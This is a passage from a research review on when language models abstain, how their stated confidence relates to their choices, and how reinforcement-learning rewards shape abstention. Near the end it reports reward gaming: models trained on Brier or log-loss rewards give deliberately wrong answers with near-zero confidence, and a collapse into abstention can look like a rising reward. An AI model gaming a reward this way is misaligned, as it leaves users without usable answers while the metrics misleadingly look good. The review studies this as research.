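Gemma's results also depend on a prompt that the researchers chose because it worked. With the prompt they used for the other models, Gemma abstained on less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. They then had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write 20 paraphrases and picked the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. Thirteen of the 20 produced abstention rates above 80% at that threshold, so the chosen prompt wasn't the only one that worked. But the other seven and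 the original didn't, although all were meant to express the same rule. Gemma can follow a threshold under a suitable prompt, but its scale of 0.66 is weak evidence of how it would behave under an ordinary prompt.

### Two measures of confidence that only partly agree

Most of these results use log-probability confidence. Stated confidence was only moderately correlated with it, at about 0.3–0.4, and was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in every model. It was nevertheless about as good at predicting which questions a model would decline. The last three columns use the scale from 0 to 1 described above for free abstention, with difficulty and the other alternative causes included in each fit:

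| Model | AUROC for correctness, stated | AUROC for correctness, log-probability | Prediction of abstention, stated | Prediction of abstention, log-probability | Prediction of abstention, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Qwen | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

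(The paper's main text and the early part of its supplement give higher AUROCs for log-probability confidence, between 0.81 and 0.90, apparently from the questions used to find the scaling constants.)

The last column shows that each measure contains some information about abstention that the other lacks. The same was true when the prompt stated a threshold, although stated confidence then added almost nothing for DeepSeek.

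Kumaran and colleagues also recorded Gemma's activations just before the model answered, in the phase with no abstention option. Even after the researchers removed everything that the two confidence measures could explain, the activations predicted later abstentions well, with an AUROC of 0.77. Question difficulty and topic couldn't account for this, and the researchers leave open what the extra information is. They also looked for a hidden signal of correctness that might have guided abstention independently of both measures, and found none.

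In the table, GPT-4o's stated confidence gave almost no indication of whether an answer was right (AUROC 0.55), yet it predicted abstention as well as a measure with an AUROC of 0.75.

### Stated confidence as readiness to commit

Kumaran's later study tests whether a model's stated confidence mainly signals whether its answer is correct. Each model first answered a question and then, in a separate prompt, gave its confidence in that answer. The researcher told it only afterwards that it could commit to the answer, which would go to a fictitious user, or abstain. Because the model had already answered every question, the researcher could also grade the answers it chose not to commit to. The design comes from experiments in which rats choose between waiting for a delayed reward and giving up.

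For each measure of confidence, Kumaran calculated one AUROC for predicting abstention and another for predicting correctness, then subtracted the second from the first. A positive difference means that the measure predicts abstention better than it predicts correctness.

The study first tested four models without reasoning: GPT-4o, Gemma 3, the newer Gemma 4 31B and a version of Qwen 3. Each answered questions from SimpleQA and from MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question. The difference for confidence stated in phrases was positive in all eight combinations of model and test, from 0.05 to 0.26. The difference for log-probability confidence ranged from −0.06 to 0.14 and was usually close to zero.

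Four reasoning models showed the same pattern for stated confidence. Kumaran tested them on these two benchmarks and two others, a set of hard graduate-level questions and HLE. The difference was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with a median of 0.16. The models wrote their own answers on HLE, so the result isn't confined to multiple-choice questions. Log-probability confidence is a poorer comparison for reasoning models because they have usually reached an answer before they write the final token, so that token's probability may not reflect earlier uncertainty.

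A positive difference can arise even when a model's stated confidence is perfectly calibrated and it abstains sensibly. Suppose a model states 90% confidence for half its answers and 60% for the other half, is right exactly that often, and abstains whenever its stated confidence is below 75%. Stated confidence then predicts abstention with an AUROC of 1, but it predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.70, because some of the 90% answers are wrong and most of the 60% answers are right. The difference is 0.30.

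To deal with this problem, Kumaran used log-probability confidence as a stand-in for the evidence behind each answer, then used a regression to measure how far each stated confidence was above or below the level predicted from this evidence. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness, these differences would be noise and would predict nothing.

The part of stated confidence that log-probability confidence didn't explain predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.77. Its AUROCs for correctness ranged from 0.40 to 0.58 and averaged 0.47, which is about chance. The part of log-probability confidence that stated confidence didn't explain did predict correctness, with a median AUROC of 0.69. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence partly measures the model's readiness to stand by its answer.

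The argument is not conclusive, because noise in a model's confidence can predict abstention if the model acts on it. A model that overestimates its chances on a question may both state high confidence and commit to the answer. The overestimate would then predict the decision but not correctness, which is the pattern Kumaran found. Stated confidence could therefore be a separate signal of readiness to commit, or a poor estimate of correctness that also guides the decision.

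A model's abstentions can match its stated confidence even when neither predicts whether its answers are correct. Suppose a model states 95% confidence on 60 questions and 50% on another 40, and the threshold is 75%. It answers the 60 and declines the 40, so its decisions match its stated confidence. If it would have got 60% right in both groups, its abstentions are no better than declining 40 questions at random.

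Kumaran's models did better than this example. In every combination of model and test, they abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones, by 3 to 26 percentage points.

### Internal signals after the answer

Kumaran also looked for the source of the pattern inside Gemma 4. The study recorded the model's activations immediately after it answered, before any mention of abstaining, and trained two simple classifiers, called probes, on them. The probe that predicted whether the answer was right reached an AUROC of about 0.66, while the probe that predicted whether the model would later abstain reached 0.94.

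Most of this information appeared only once the model had an answer. At the end of the question, before the model had seen the options, the probe for abstention reached 0.68 and the probe for correctness reached 0.53, which is close to chance. The two probes relied on almost entirely separate patterns in the activations.

The high figure shows that a simple calculation on Gemma's activations is enough to predict whether the model will abstain. A similar calculation does much worse at predicting whether the answer is right. The figure doesn't mean that Gemma had already decided to abstain, because the model always gave its most probable reply, and so its later decision followed automatically from the question, the answer and the prompt.

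A second steering experiment avoided the main weakness of the one with Gemma 3. Kumaran built one vector from answers with high and low stated confidence and another from answers with high and low log-probability confidence. Both used activations recorded before the model was offered the option to abstain, so neither vector could merely represent a preference for that option. Because the vectors overlapped, Kumaran removed their shared part from each.

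Each of the remaining vectors changed how often Gemma 4 abstained on 200 new questions. Pushing the stated-confidence vector down made the model abstain more. Pushing it up had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. This is better evidence than the first steering experiment that confidence affects abstention, and that the decision depends on something that stated confidence reflects and the log-probabilities don't capture. However, Kumaran tested this only on Gemma 4 and not on Gemma 3, whose two vectors were too similar to separate.

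## Experiments that put one decision as a threshold, a cost and a bet

Models given a penalty usually abstained too little, while most of those given a confidence threshold abstained too much. The wording of the rule may not have caused this difference, because the experiments also differed in their models, questions, reply formats and measures of confidence. Smolin and Wilder (2026) isolated the wording in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* by giving each model the same case and stating the same break-even point as a probability threshold, as a cost of errors and as a bet.

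The cases came from three domains, with 500 in each. In the medical domain, the model reads a patient's profile from a US health survey and decides whether to recommend screening for chronic kidney disease. In the Werewolf domain, it reads part of a game whose players try to identify the werewolves hidden among them, and decides whether to vote against a particular player. Each scientific case describes two versions of a survey experiment, and the model decides which one researchers should study further, based on which will probably produce the higher average response.

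### Three wordings with one break-even point

In the threshold version of the kidney decision, Smolin and Wilder told the model to recommend screening if the probability of disease was at least a given figure. In the cost version, they told it that missing a patient with the disease was r times as costly as screening a healthy one. In the bet version, a model that accepted the bet won r points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise, while a model that declined scored 0.

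Suppose the patient has the disease with probability p. Screening then has an expected cost of 1 − p, from the chance that the patient is healthy, and not screening has an expected cost of rp. These are equal when p = 1/(1 + r). The bet has an expected value of rp − (1 − p), which is zero at the same p. The four values of r give these matched prompts:

| r | Threshold for acting | Cost of a missed case, in false alarms | Bet | Confidence needed to justify not acting |
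|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 2 | Win 2 or lose 1 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 20% | 4 | Win 4 or lose 1 | 80% |
| 9 | 10% | 9 | Win 9 or lose 1 | 90% |
| 19 | 5% | 19 | Win 19 or lose 1 | 95% |

Each case had 16 prompts, 12 of which are in the table. The other four were a decision with no stated rule and three requests for the probability itself: as a number, as a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice among five ranges. The nine models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small, old model, to GPT-5.6 Terra.

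### One hidden degree of belief

If a model acts on a belief about each case, its 16 replies about that case should fit together. To test this, Smolin and Wilder assumed that every case had a hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and fitted one curve for each decision prompt:

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z.

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and about −1.4 at 20%. If α is 1.4 and β is 1, the model acts about half the time at a belief of 20% and about 63% of the time at 30%. If α is 4.2 and β is 3, it still acts about half the time at 20%, but about 84% of the time at 30%. A larger β means the model's choices are closer to a sharp threshold.

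The fit assumes that a model's stated probability equals z on average, so the halfway point is an implied threshold on the scale of the model's stated confidence.

Smolin and Wilder set aside a fifth of the cases for testing. They inferred z for these cases from the three probability replies and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one barely improved the predictions, so there was no evidence of, for example, a separate level of caution that varied from case to case.

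For the best models, predicting from a single stated probability gave over 90% of the improvement over chance that the full set of replies gave. For example, if the full set ordered 90% of pairs correctly, 40 points above chance, the stated probability alone would order at least 86% correctly. For weaker models, the stated probability was a significantly worse summary of the replies.

These figures measure how well a stated probability predicts what the model will do, not whether the probability is accurate. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* similarly found that GPT-4o's stated confidence was nearly useless for identifying right answers but helped predict which questions it would decline.

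### Shifts in the threshold between wordings

A model can put cases in a consistent order and still use the wrong threshold, so Smolin and Wilder also compared the implied thresholds with the instructed ones. Of the three models they plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds, followed by Qwen3 32B and then Gemma 3 4B. The weaker models' thresholds also depended on the wording, and these models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to act under the equivalent threshold or cost. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models.

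Risk aversion could explain the gap between wordings, as Smolin and Wilder note. A model that gave extra weight to losses would bet only at better odds, but in the cost wording both mistakes are losses, so the extra weight would cancel out. An inaccurate stated probability can't explain the gap, because it would shift all three thresholds together.

In a stricter test, the researchers fitted a shared curve to two of the wordings in two of the domains, then used it to predict decisions under the third wording in the third domain. The predictions stayed highly accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for the others. The most capable models' responses to thresholds and costs could therefore predict their responses to bets, even in a domain not used to fit the curve.

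Some disagreement between a model's stated probability and its decision can arise simply because the model reasons afresh each time. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Asking for confidence and a decision in separate conversations prevents one reply from influencing the other, but the two may then follow different reasoning.

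### Whether choices contain information that stated beliefs leave out

Yamin and colleagues looked for gaps between stated beliefs and choices without assuming what the model's threshold should be. Suppose a model estimates a 30% risk of heart disease for each of 100 patients, 30 of whom have it, and diagnoses 40 of them. If the 30% is the belief behind its choices, the 40 patients it diagnosed should be no more likely to be ill than the other 60. The model might diagnose some patients and not others at random, but not because of further evidence about the illness, since that evidence should have changed the 30%.

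If 18 of the 40 diagnosed patients are ill (45%) but only 12 of the other 60 are (20%), the model used information in its diagnoses that it left out of its stated risk. Once the stated belief is known, the choice and the outcome should be independent. This holds whatever the model's preferences, including many kinds of risk aversion, because preferences only determine how it turns a belief into a choice.

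Yamin and colleagues applied the test to four diagnostic tasks, with 200 patients each and five repetitions. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. All 16 combinations of model and task failed a direct statistical test of independence. Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not change this result, as expected, because if every 30% becomes 40%, the patients who shared a probability before still share one.

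To see how much information was missing, the researchers trained a simple predictor of illness on the stated probability alone, then added the model's choice. The table gives the percentage reduction in squared prediction error from adding the choice:

| Model | Heart disease | Crying infants | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4 | 6.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
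| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 30.1 | 15.2 |

(The diabetes figure for Llama follows from the published averages.) Eight of the 16 improvements were clearly above zero, including all four for heart disease. Llama's stated probabilities left out the most information. For the other three models, the stated probability was a good summary on some tasks but a poor one on heart disease, so a model may pass on one kind of question and fail on another.

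A model that chose at random would pass this test, because its choices would contain no information. Yamin and colleagues therefore also required choices to shift consistently towards actions that are more valuable if the patient is ill as the stated probability rises. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly met this requirement. Six were compatible with choices that sometimes stayed the same as the probability rose, and Llama's choices on the fever task clearly violated the requirement.

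The same method could test Wang and colleagues' suggestion that a model's decisions reflect its real confidence better than its words do. An examiner would take all the questions on which a model stated, say, 80% confidence and check whether it was wrong more often on those it declined than on those it answered. This requires a model that declines a fair number of questions. Most of the models in RiskEval answered almost everything, so their decisions would add little information to their stated confidence.

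Smolin and Wilder also ran a version of the independence test and found only small violations for their most capable models, below 5% relative to how common the outcome was. Their version is easier to pass because it uses the belief inferred from all 16 replies, including the decision under test. Still, it is reassuring that one number captured nearly all the information about the outcome in these models' choices.

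### Bets and searches that contradict a model's confidence

Older models did much worse when the test involved a market. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the probability of future events. They then showed each model the odds from the forecasting site Metaculus and asked which side it would bet on and how much of $100 it would bet.

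As a check, the researchers first offered the models bets on a fair coin. If the market price implies a 25% chance of heads, a share that pays $1 on heads costs 25 cents and is worth 50 cents on average. A bettor who wants the highest average return should put the whole $100 on heads. GPT-4o and both Gemini models did this, and every model except Gemma 2 9B consistently picked the right side.

On the real questions, no model bet on the side implied by its own confidence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often took the wrong side in most cases. The pattern was systematic, since each model usually took the same side whether the researchers told it to maximise its average winnings or to follow a more cautious formula.

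The models may have been betting on the outcome they rated more likely instead of the one the market had underpriced. Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance and the market gives it 75%. The model should bet against the event, because a share in "no" costs 25 cents and is worth 40 cents by the model's estimate. A model that bets on the more likely outcome would choose "yes". The coin toss couldn't reveal this mistake, since neither side of a fair coin is more likely.

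The market's odds are also evidence, so a model might reasonably revise its 60% after seeing them, but this is a weaker explanation for betting on the wrong side. A model that moved from 60% to 70% should still bet against the event at 75%, and one that adopted the market's figure would have no reason to bet.

Smolin and Wilder's bets avoid both problems. The researchers set the odds themselves, so the odds contain no information about the case, and the model only has to accept or decline a bet on one side. Their better results may therefore come partly from the simpler task, as well as from newer models.

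Pal and colleagues' second experiment is closer to abstention. They asked models trivia questions and offered a search tool that would give "reliably correct answers", to be used only when the model was unsure. They let each model apply its own threshold for "unsure" and checked only whether it searched more often as its confidence fell. Most models scored moderately above zero, and some scored near zero, on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is perfect consistency. Models often failed to search even when their measured confidence was close to zero.

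In a third experiment, the researchers told models that their answers were wrong and recorded which answers the models changed. Models were again only moderately more likely to keep the answers they were confident in. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent in this experiment, although both had done badly in the market, so a model's consistency in one kind of decision does not reliably predict its consistency in another.

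Better-calibrated models weren't reliably more consistent. Averaged over the experiments, consistency had a correlation of 0.17 with calibration and 0.51 with task performance. Both figures are imprecise because there were only seven models, but the second agrees with Smolin and Wilder's finding that stronger models act more coherently.

Pal and colleagues consider two explanations for these mismatches. The measures of confidence may miss the belief that the model acts on, or the model may have no stable belief to act on. They think both are partly true. Smolin and Wilder's results make the second explanation less likely for the strongest recent models, at least on the kinds of cases they tested.

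### Why penalties and thresholds led to opposite errors

GPT-4o abstained too little under penalties and too much under thresholds, so differences in model strength can't fully explain why models made these opposite errors. When Wu and colleagues told it that a wrong answer on GPQA would lose 8 points, its score barely rose. The scores imply that it would have got about 52% right if it had answered every question, so it should have declined far more. When Kumaran and colleagues gave it a threshold, it abstained far more than the instruction required. The two studies used different questions and may have used different versions of GPT-4o, but both errors were large.

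The need to work out a threshold from a penalty doesn't seem to explain why models with penalties abstained less, though it is a more natural explanation. A model that can't do the calculation might ignore the penalty and answer as usual, but in Wu and colleagues' pure gamble, models managed the necessary reasoning when they had no question to answer. Moon's comparison of the two wordings gives more direct evidence. Small models abstained slightly more often when Moon stated a penalty than when Moon stated the equivalent threshold, the opposite of what we would expect if the calculation were the obstacle.

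Smolin and Wilder's weaker models are also evidence in the other direction, since they tended to be more cautious about a bet than about the equivalent threshold. If the same were true when models bet on their own answers, penalties would lead to more abstention than thresholds do.

The format of the reply probably affects abstention more than whether the prompt states a threshold or a penalty. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, models chose one of four digits to answer or a fifth to decline. RiskEval's prompt instructed models to give a best answer and a confidence figure, so a model that declined had to depart from most of its instructions. In Moon's experiment, limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention far more than changing from a threshold to a penalty did.

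Listing abstention among the options isn't enough by itself. When Wu and colleagues let models choose N instead of A, B, C or D, the models still refused too rarely. Those models had to write out their reasoning first, whereas Kumaran and colleagues limited GPT-4o, Qwen and Gemma to three tokens. A model that has just argued for option B may be more inclined to submit it, which may partly explain why Wu and colleagues' separate calls helped.

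DeepSeek's behavior is slight evidence for this idea. Kumaran and colleagues allowed it up to 5,000 tokens because it wrote long replies despite instructions to give only a number. In their threshold experiment, it was also the only model that seemed too willing to answer. But it abstained often when the prompt warned it to be careful, so writing at length doesn't always stop a model from abstaining. The models Smolin and Wilder tested also reasoned before every decision, and the best of them still followed the rule closely.

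The threshold experiment may also have encouraged abstention by offering an oracle's advice in return, while RiskEval offered nothing. But Pal and colleagues' models didn't reliably search when their confidence was low, even though their search tool was as good as an oracle. The instruction to use it only when unsure may have discouraged them from searching.

Finally, the studies compared models' decisions with different measures of confidence. RiskEval used stated confidence, which is often too high, so it probably understates how many questions a model should decline. The threshold experiment used recalibrated log-probabilities, so some of the apparent over-abstention could come from models rating their answers as less likely to be correct than those probabilities imply. The choice of measure can't explain RiskEval's losses, though, because the models would have scored better by declining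 every question.

Kumaran's later study raises the possibility that stated confidence partly measures a model's readiness to stand by its answer. If so, it may behave differently from a stated probability that a patient has kidney disease, where the model has no earlier answer to defend. Smolin and Wilder needed only one hidden number to predict decisions about outside events, but in the experiments on models' own answers, stated confidence and log-probability confidence each helped predict abstention in ways the other didn't.

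Smolin and Wilder's results therefore can't settle the matter. Smolin and Wilder never asked a model whether its own answer was right, and only their bets included anything like abstention, since declining a bet pays 0. The threshold and cost prompts always required one of two actions. Their highest threshold for acting was 33.3%. On a model's own answers, the same four bets would correspond to penalties between about 0.05 and 0.5, and at those penalties a model that answered every question would rarely lose much. GPT-5.6 Terra could follow all their prompts closely and still answer too often at a penalty of 10.

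Researchers could separate the remaining explanations by giving recent models the same questions under all three wordings, at thresholds from 50% to 95%, and varying the reply format independently. If the payoff wording caused RiskEval's low abstention, models should still abstain too rarely when they choose among five digits, one of which means abstaining. If the open reply format caused it, models should answer too readily in that format even when the prompt states the threshold.

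## Training experiments with one fixed penalty

In training experiments, the score is a reward that changes the model's weights, not just a rule in the prompt. Many of these experiments build on TruthRL, a method that Zhepei Wei and colleagues introduced in 2025. Its ternary reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the same as a penalty of 1, so the break-even threshold is 50%.

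In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) credit the original TruthRL study with reducing hallucination rates by 19.1%. That figure can't show whether the model learned to recognise its likely errors, because hedging indiscriminately also reduces the number of wrong answers. Other researchers have since repeated the training and published enough detail to examine this question further.

### How a group of replies changes the model

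TruthRL uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. For each training question, the model writes several replies, which usually differ. A grader gives each reply a reward. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from it and usually divides the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how much the group's rewards vary. The result is the reply's advantage. The program then adjusts the model's weights to make replies with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

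Suppose a group of eight replies contains one right answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions. The rewards add up to 1 − 5 + 0 = −4, so the average is −0.5:

| Reply | Number in group | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage after dividing by 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.12 |
| Wrong | 5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.71 |
| Abstention | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

Each abstention scores 0.5 above the average, so the update makes abstaining more likely, even though the model also gave a correct answer to the same question.

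Given the model's current ability, more abstention is reasonable. The model was right in one of six attempts, and at that rate an answer loses two-thirds of a point on average. But training could also have taught it the right answer, and a model that abstains more has fewer chances to find it. At this group's rates, a new group of eight would have about a 66% chance of containing at least one right answer. If the abstention rate rose from 25% to 75%, that chance would fall to 29%.

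In general, the reward makes abstention more likely when a group has more wrong answers than right ones, and less likely when it has more right ones, which matches the 50% threshold. If all eight replies are abstentions, however, every reward equals the average of 0, so the reward has no effect on the weights. The model can't learn anything more about the question until it happens to attempt an answer.

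### Well-chosen abstentions at the cost of right answers

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained two small open models on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They compared TruthRL's reward with a reward for right answers only, under which an abstention earns no more than an error. For Llama, the table also includes their own method, KARL. The last two columns rescore their results in points per 100 questions:

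| Model and training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −17 | −127 |
| Llama, right answers only | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 13 | −75 |
| Llama, TruthRL's reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23 | 0 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26 | −7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −22 | −111 |
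| Qwen, right answers only | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% | −26 | −152 |
| Qwen, TruthRL's reward | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 7 | −3 |

With TruthRL's reward, Llama declined more than half of the questions, but it did so selectively. If the version trained on right answers only had declined the same share at random, it would have got about 26 right and 20 wrong, for a score of 6. Llama scored 23 with TruthRL's reward.

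Llama gave up some right answers. If it could have got 56% right by answering everything, as the other version did, then about 21 of the 54 answers it withheld per 100 questions, or about 40%, would have been right. At a penalty of 1, it still did better by declining them all than by answering them all. Qwen was even more cautious and, by the same reasoning, withheld about 25 right answers and avoided about 58 wrong ones.

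A higher score can come from better choices about when to abstain or from better answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, separated these effects. They used TruthRL's reward to train three models on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, in a separate run for each model and dataset. For comparison, they made each model answer every question before this training, then withheld its least confident answers until its coverage matched the trained model's.

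Semantic entropy was the best method Zhang and colleagues found for choosing which of the untrained models' answers to withhold. It involves sampling ten more answers to the same question, grouping those that mean the same thing, and treating disagreement as low confidence. Of the questions that the TruthRL models declined, the untrained models had got 84.3% wrong. Of the answers withheld using semantic entropy, 84.6% were wrong, compared with 59.5% using a simpler measure, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

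The trained models were good at choosing which questions to decline, but no better than untrained models using semantic entropy. At the same coverage, the TruthRL models still got fewer of their answers wrong (27% compared with 31%), because training had also taught them to answer more questions correctly. They are also more practical, since they can decide whether to answer in a single reply, without the ten extra samples that semantic entropy needs.

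### Early collapse into abstention

Gao and colleagues also tracked abstentions and accuracy during training. With TruthRL's reward, abstentions rose rapidly while accuracy fell. They report that models often ended up abstaining on every question, though the Llama model in their main comparison still answered 46% of questions. When they rewarded only right answers, abstentions disappeared early on and accuracy kept rising.

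They trace the rise in abstention to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, where abstentions always score above average. Groups with a right answer may discourage abstention, but these were less common among the groups that could affect how often the model abstained. The model therefore learned to abstain before it had learned many new answers, and by then most of its groups gave no training signal.

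If a generous reward for abstaining were the cause, a smaller one should help. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5 7B with several rewards for abstaining, while keeping the reward at 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If an abstention earns r, the break-even threshold is (1 + r)/2, by the formula given earlier for rewarded abstentions. At r = −1, an abstention is as bad as an error and the threshold is 0. At r = −0.9, the model should abstain only when its chance of being right is below 5%.

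With a reward of −1, the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9, its coverage dropped abruptly on all three sets of questions. Raising the reward further, to −0.75, −0.5 and 0, made little difference, and coverage didn't always move in the expected direction.

The results for all three models show how weak the control was. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set, coverage was as follows:

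| Reward for abstaining | Break-even threshold | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 55.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.8% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 55.4% |

On PopQA, Llama's coverage even rose from 38% to 46% as the threshold went from 25% to 75%.

Dividing by the standard deviation may explain both the sudden drop and the lack of change afterwards, assuming that Zhang and colleagues used GRPO in its usual form. Compare the group from the earlier example with a group of six wrong answers and two abstentions:

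| Reward for abstaining | Abstention minus average, 6 wrong and 2 abstentions | Advantage after division | Abstention minus average, 1 right, 5 wrong and 2 abstentions | Advantage after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.075 | 1.73 | −0.175 | −0.27 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 1.73 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

In the group with no right answer, cutting the gap between an abstention and an error from 1 point to 0.1 also makes the standard deviation ten times smaller, so the advantage stays the same. When abstaining earns −0.9, the push towards abstaining in this group is more than six times as strong as the push away from it in the group with a right answer. Before dividing by the standard deviation, it was less than half as strong. When abstaining earns −1, all eight replies in the group without a right answer earn the same reward, so the push towards abstaining disappears. This fits the sharp change between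 −1 and −0.9.

### A proof that a penalty can silence a model

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation, which doesn't depend on dividing by the standard deviation. In *Abstention as an Action*, they prove that training with an error penalty can push a model towards abstaining on every question, even when some of its answers are worth giving. Their proof concerns a simplified model that first decides whether to answer. It assumes that answering every question would lose points on average and that the same few parameters control the decision for all questions.

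For example, suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right on 30 questions and a 20% chance on another 70, and the penalty is 1. The best policy is to answer only the first 30, for an expected score of 18. Answering all 100 has an expected score of −24. Early in training, the losses on the 70 hard questions outweigh the gains on the 30 easy ones, so the model becomes less willing to answer any question. Che and colleagues also prove that this wouldn't happen if the model had a separate setting for each question. Each setting would then move in the right direction, and with a weak enough pull towards the original model, the trained model would answer only the 30 easy questions.

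As the model stops answering, it almost stops learning whether to answer, so it can't easily recover by learning to answer the 30 easy questions again. If it answers with probability P, the effect of the reward on its willingness to answer is proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.01 when P is 1%.

Developers usually add a KL penalty to the training objective, which pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. Che and colleagues show that this can fail to prevent a collapse, even though the original model answered most questions, because the pull is also proportional to P(1 − P) and so weakens along with the effect of the reward. In one of their examples, a KL penalty of ordinary strength would balance the effect of the reward only once the model answered about one question in ten trillion.

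A developer watching the average reward could easily mistake the collapse for steady improvement. In the example, the average reward climbs from −0.24 per question towards 0 as the model stops answering. The model can in principle recover, but this may take an extremely long time.

Che and colleagues also found that dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the penalty the developer chose. In a group of seven abstentions and one answer, the answer's advantage is 2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong. These values are the same whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because a larger penalty for a wrong answer increases the standard deviation by the same factor. Once answers are rare, training therefore works as though the penalty were 1, and a developer who sets a penalty of 9 to require 90% confidence is in effect requiring only 50%.

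Che and colleagues tested the theory on language models of two sizes. Within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions that it could still solve. A single run with a model of 7 billion parameters also showed the late recovery that the theory predicts. These tests matter because, as Che and colleagues acknowledge, the proof doesn't strictly cover ordinary language models, in which the same parameters determine both whether the model answers and what it says.

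This theory doesn't fit the drop at −0.9 well, though Zhang and colleagues cite it to explain their results. The theory applies only when answering loses points on average, but the model was right far more often than the 5% threshold, so answering everything would have scored better on average than abstaining on everything. Groups without a right answer are a more likely cause of the drop.

### Rewards for stated confidence alone

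Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model would have to answer every question and state its confidence, and answers would be shown or withheld based on a confidence threshold set outside the model. The training reward would combine a proper scoring rule for the stated confidence with a reward for correct answers.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, studied training without the reward for being right. They trained Qwen 3 4B and other small models to give an answer and a confidence c. One reward was the Brier score, the squared-error rule described earlier, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. Another was log loss, which takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome.

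Both rules encourage a model to report its confidence in a given answer honestly, but a model in training can also change its answer. If it has a 60% chance of being right and says so, its expected Brier reward is −0.6 × 0.16 − 0.4 × 0.36 = −0.24. If it instead gives an answer that is certain to be wrong, with a confidence close to 0, its reward is close to 0, the highest possible, because it has predicted the outcome almost perfectly. Replying "Unknown" with the same confidence earns the same reward, because the grader marks it wrong.

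The table shows the expected reward for an honest attempt under four rules. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence close to 0 earns about 0 under all of them:

| Rule | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Honest attempt at p = 60% | Honest attempt at p = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | −(1 − c)² | −c² | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| Log loss | ln c | ln(1 − c) | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Brier-1 | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | 0.36 | 0.16 |
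| Brier-2 | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | 0.12 | −0.08 |

Brier-1 adds 1 point for a right answer. An honest attempt then earns p² on average, where p is the model's chance of being right. This is always above 0 and grows with p, so giving up never earns more. Brier-2 adds the same 1 point but doubles the weight on confidence. An honest attempt then earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is below 0 when p is less than 50%, so giving up becomes worthwhile at the same threshold that TruthRL's reward sets for abstaining.

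Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 3 4B on reading-comprehension questions from which they had removed some of the source documents. Before training, the model got 31% right. Training on log loss reduced this to 0.06%, and training on the Brier score reduced it to 1.0%. Training on Brier-1 raised accuracy to 41.7%, close to the 43.7% the model reached when rewarded only for right answers.

The model trained on log loss had an expected calibration error of 0.005, the lowest of any version. Its confidence was almost always close to 0 and its answers were almost always wrong, so its confidence matched its accuracy.

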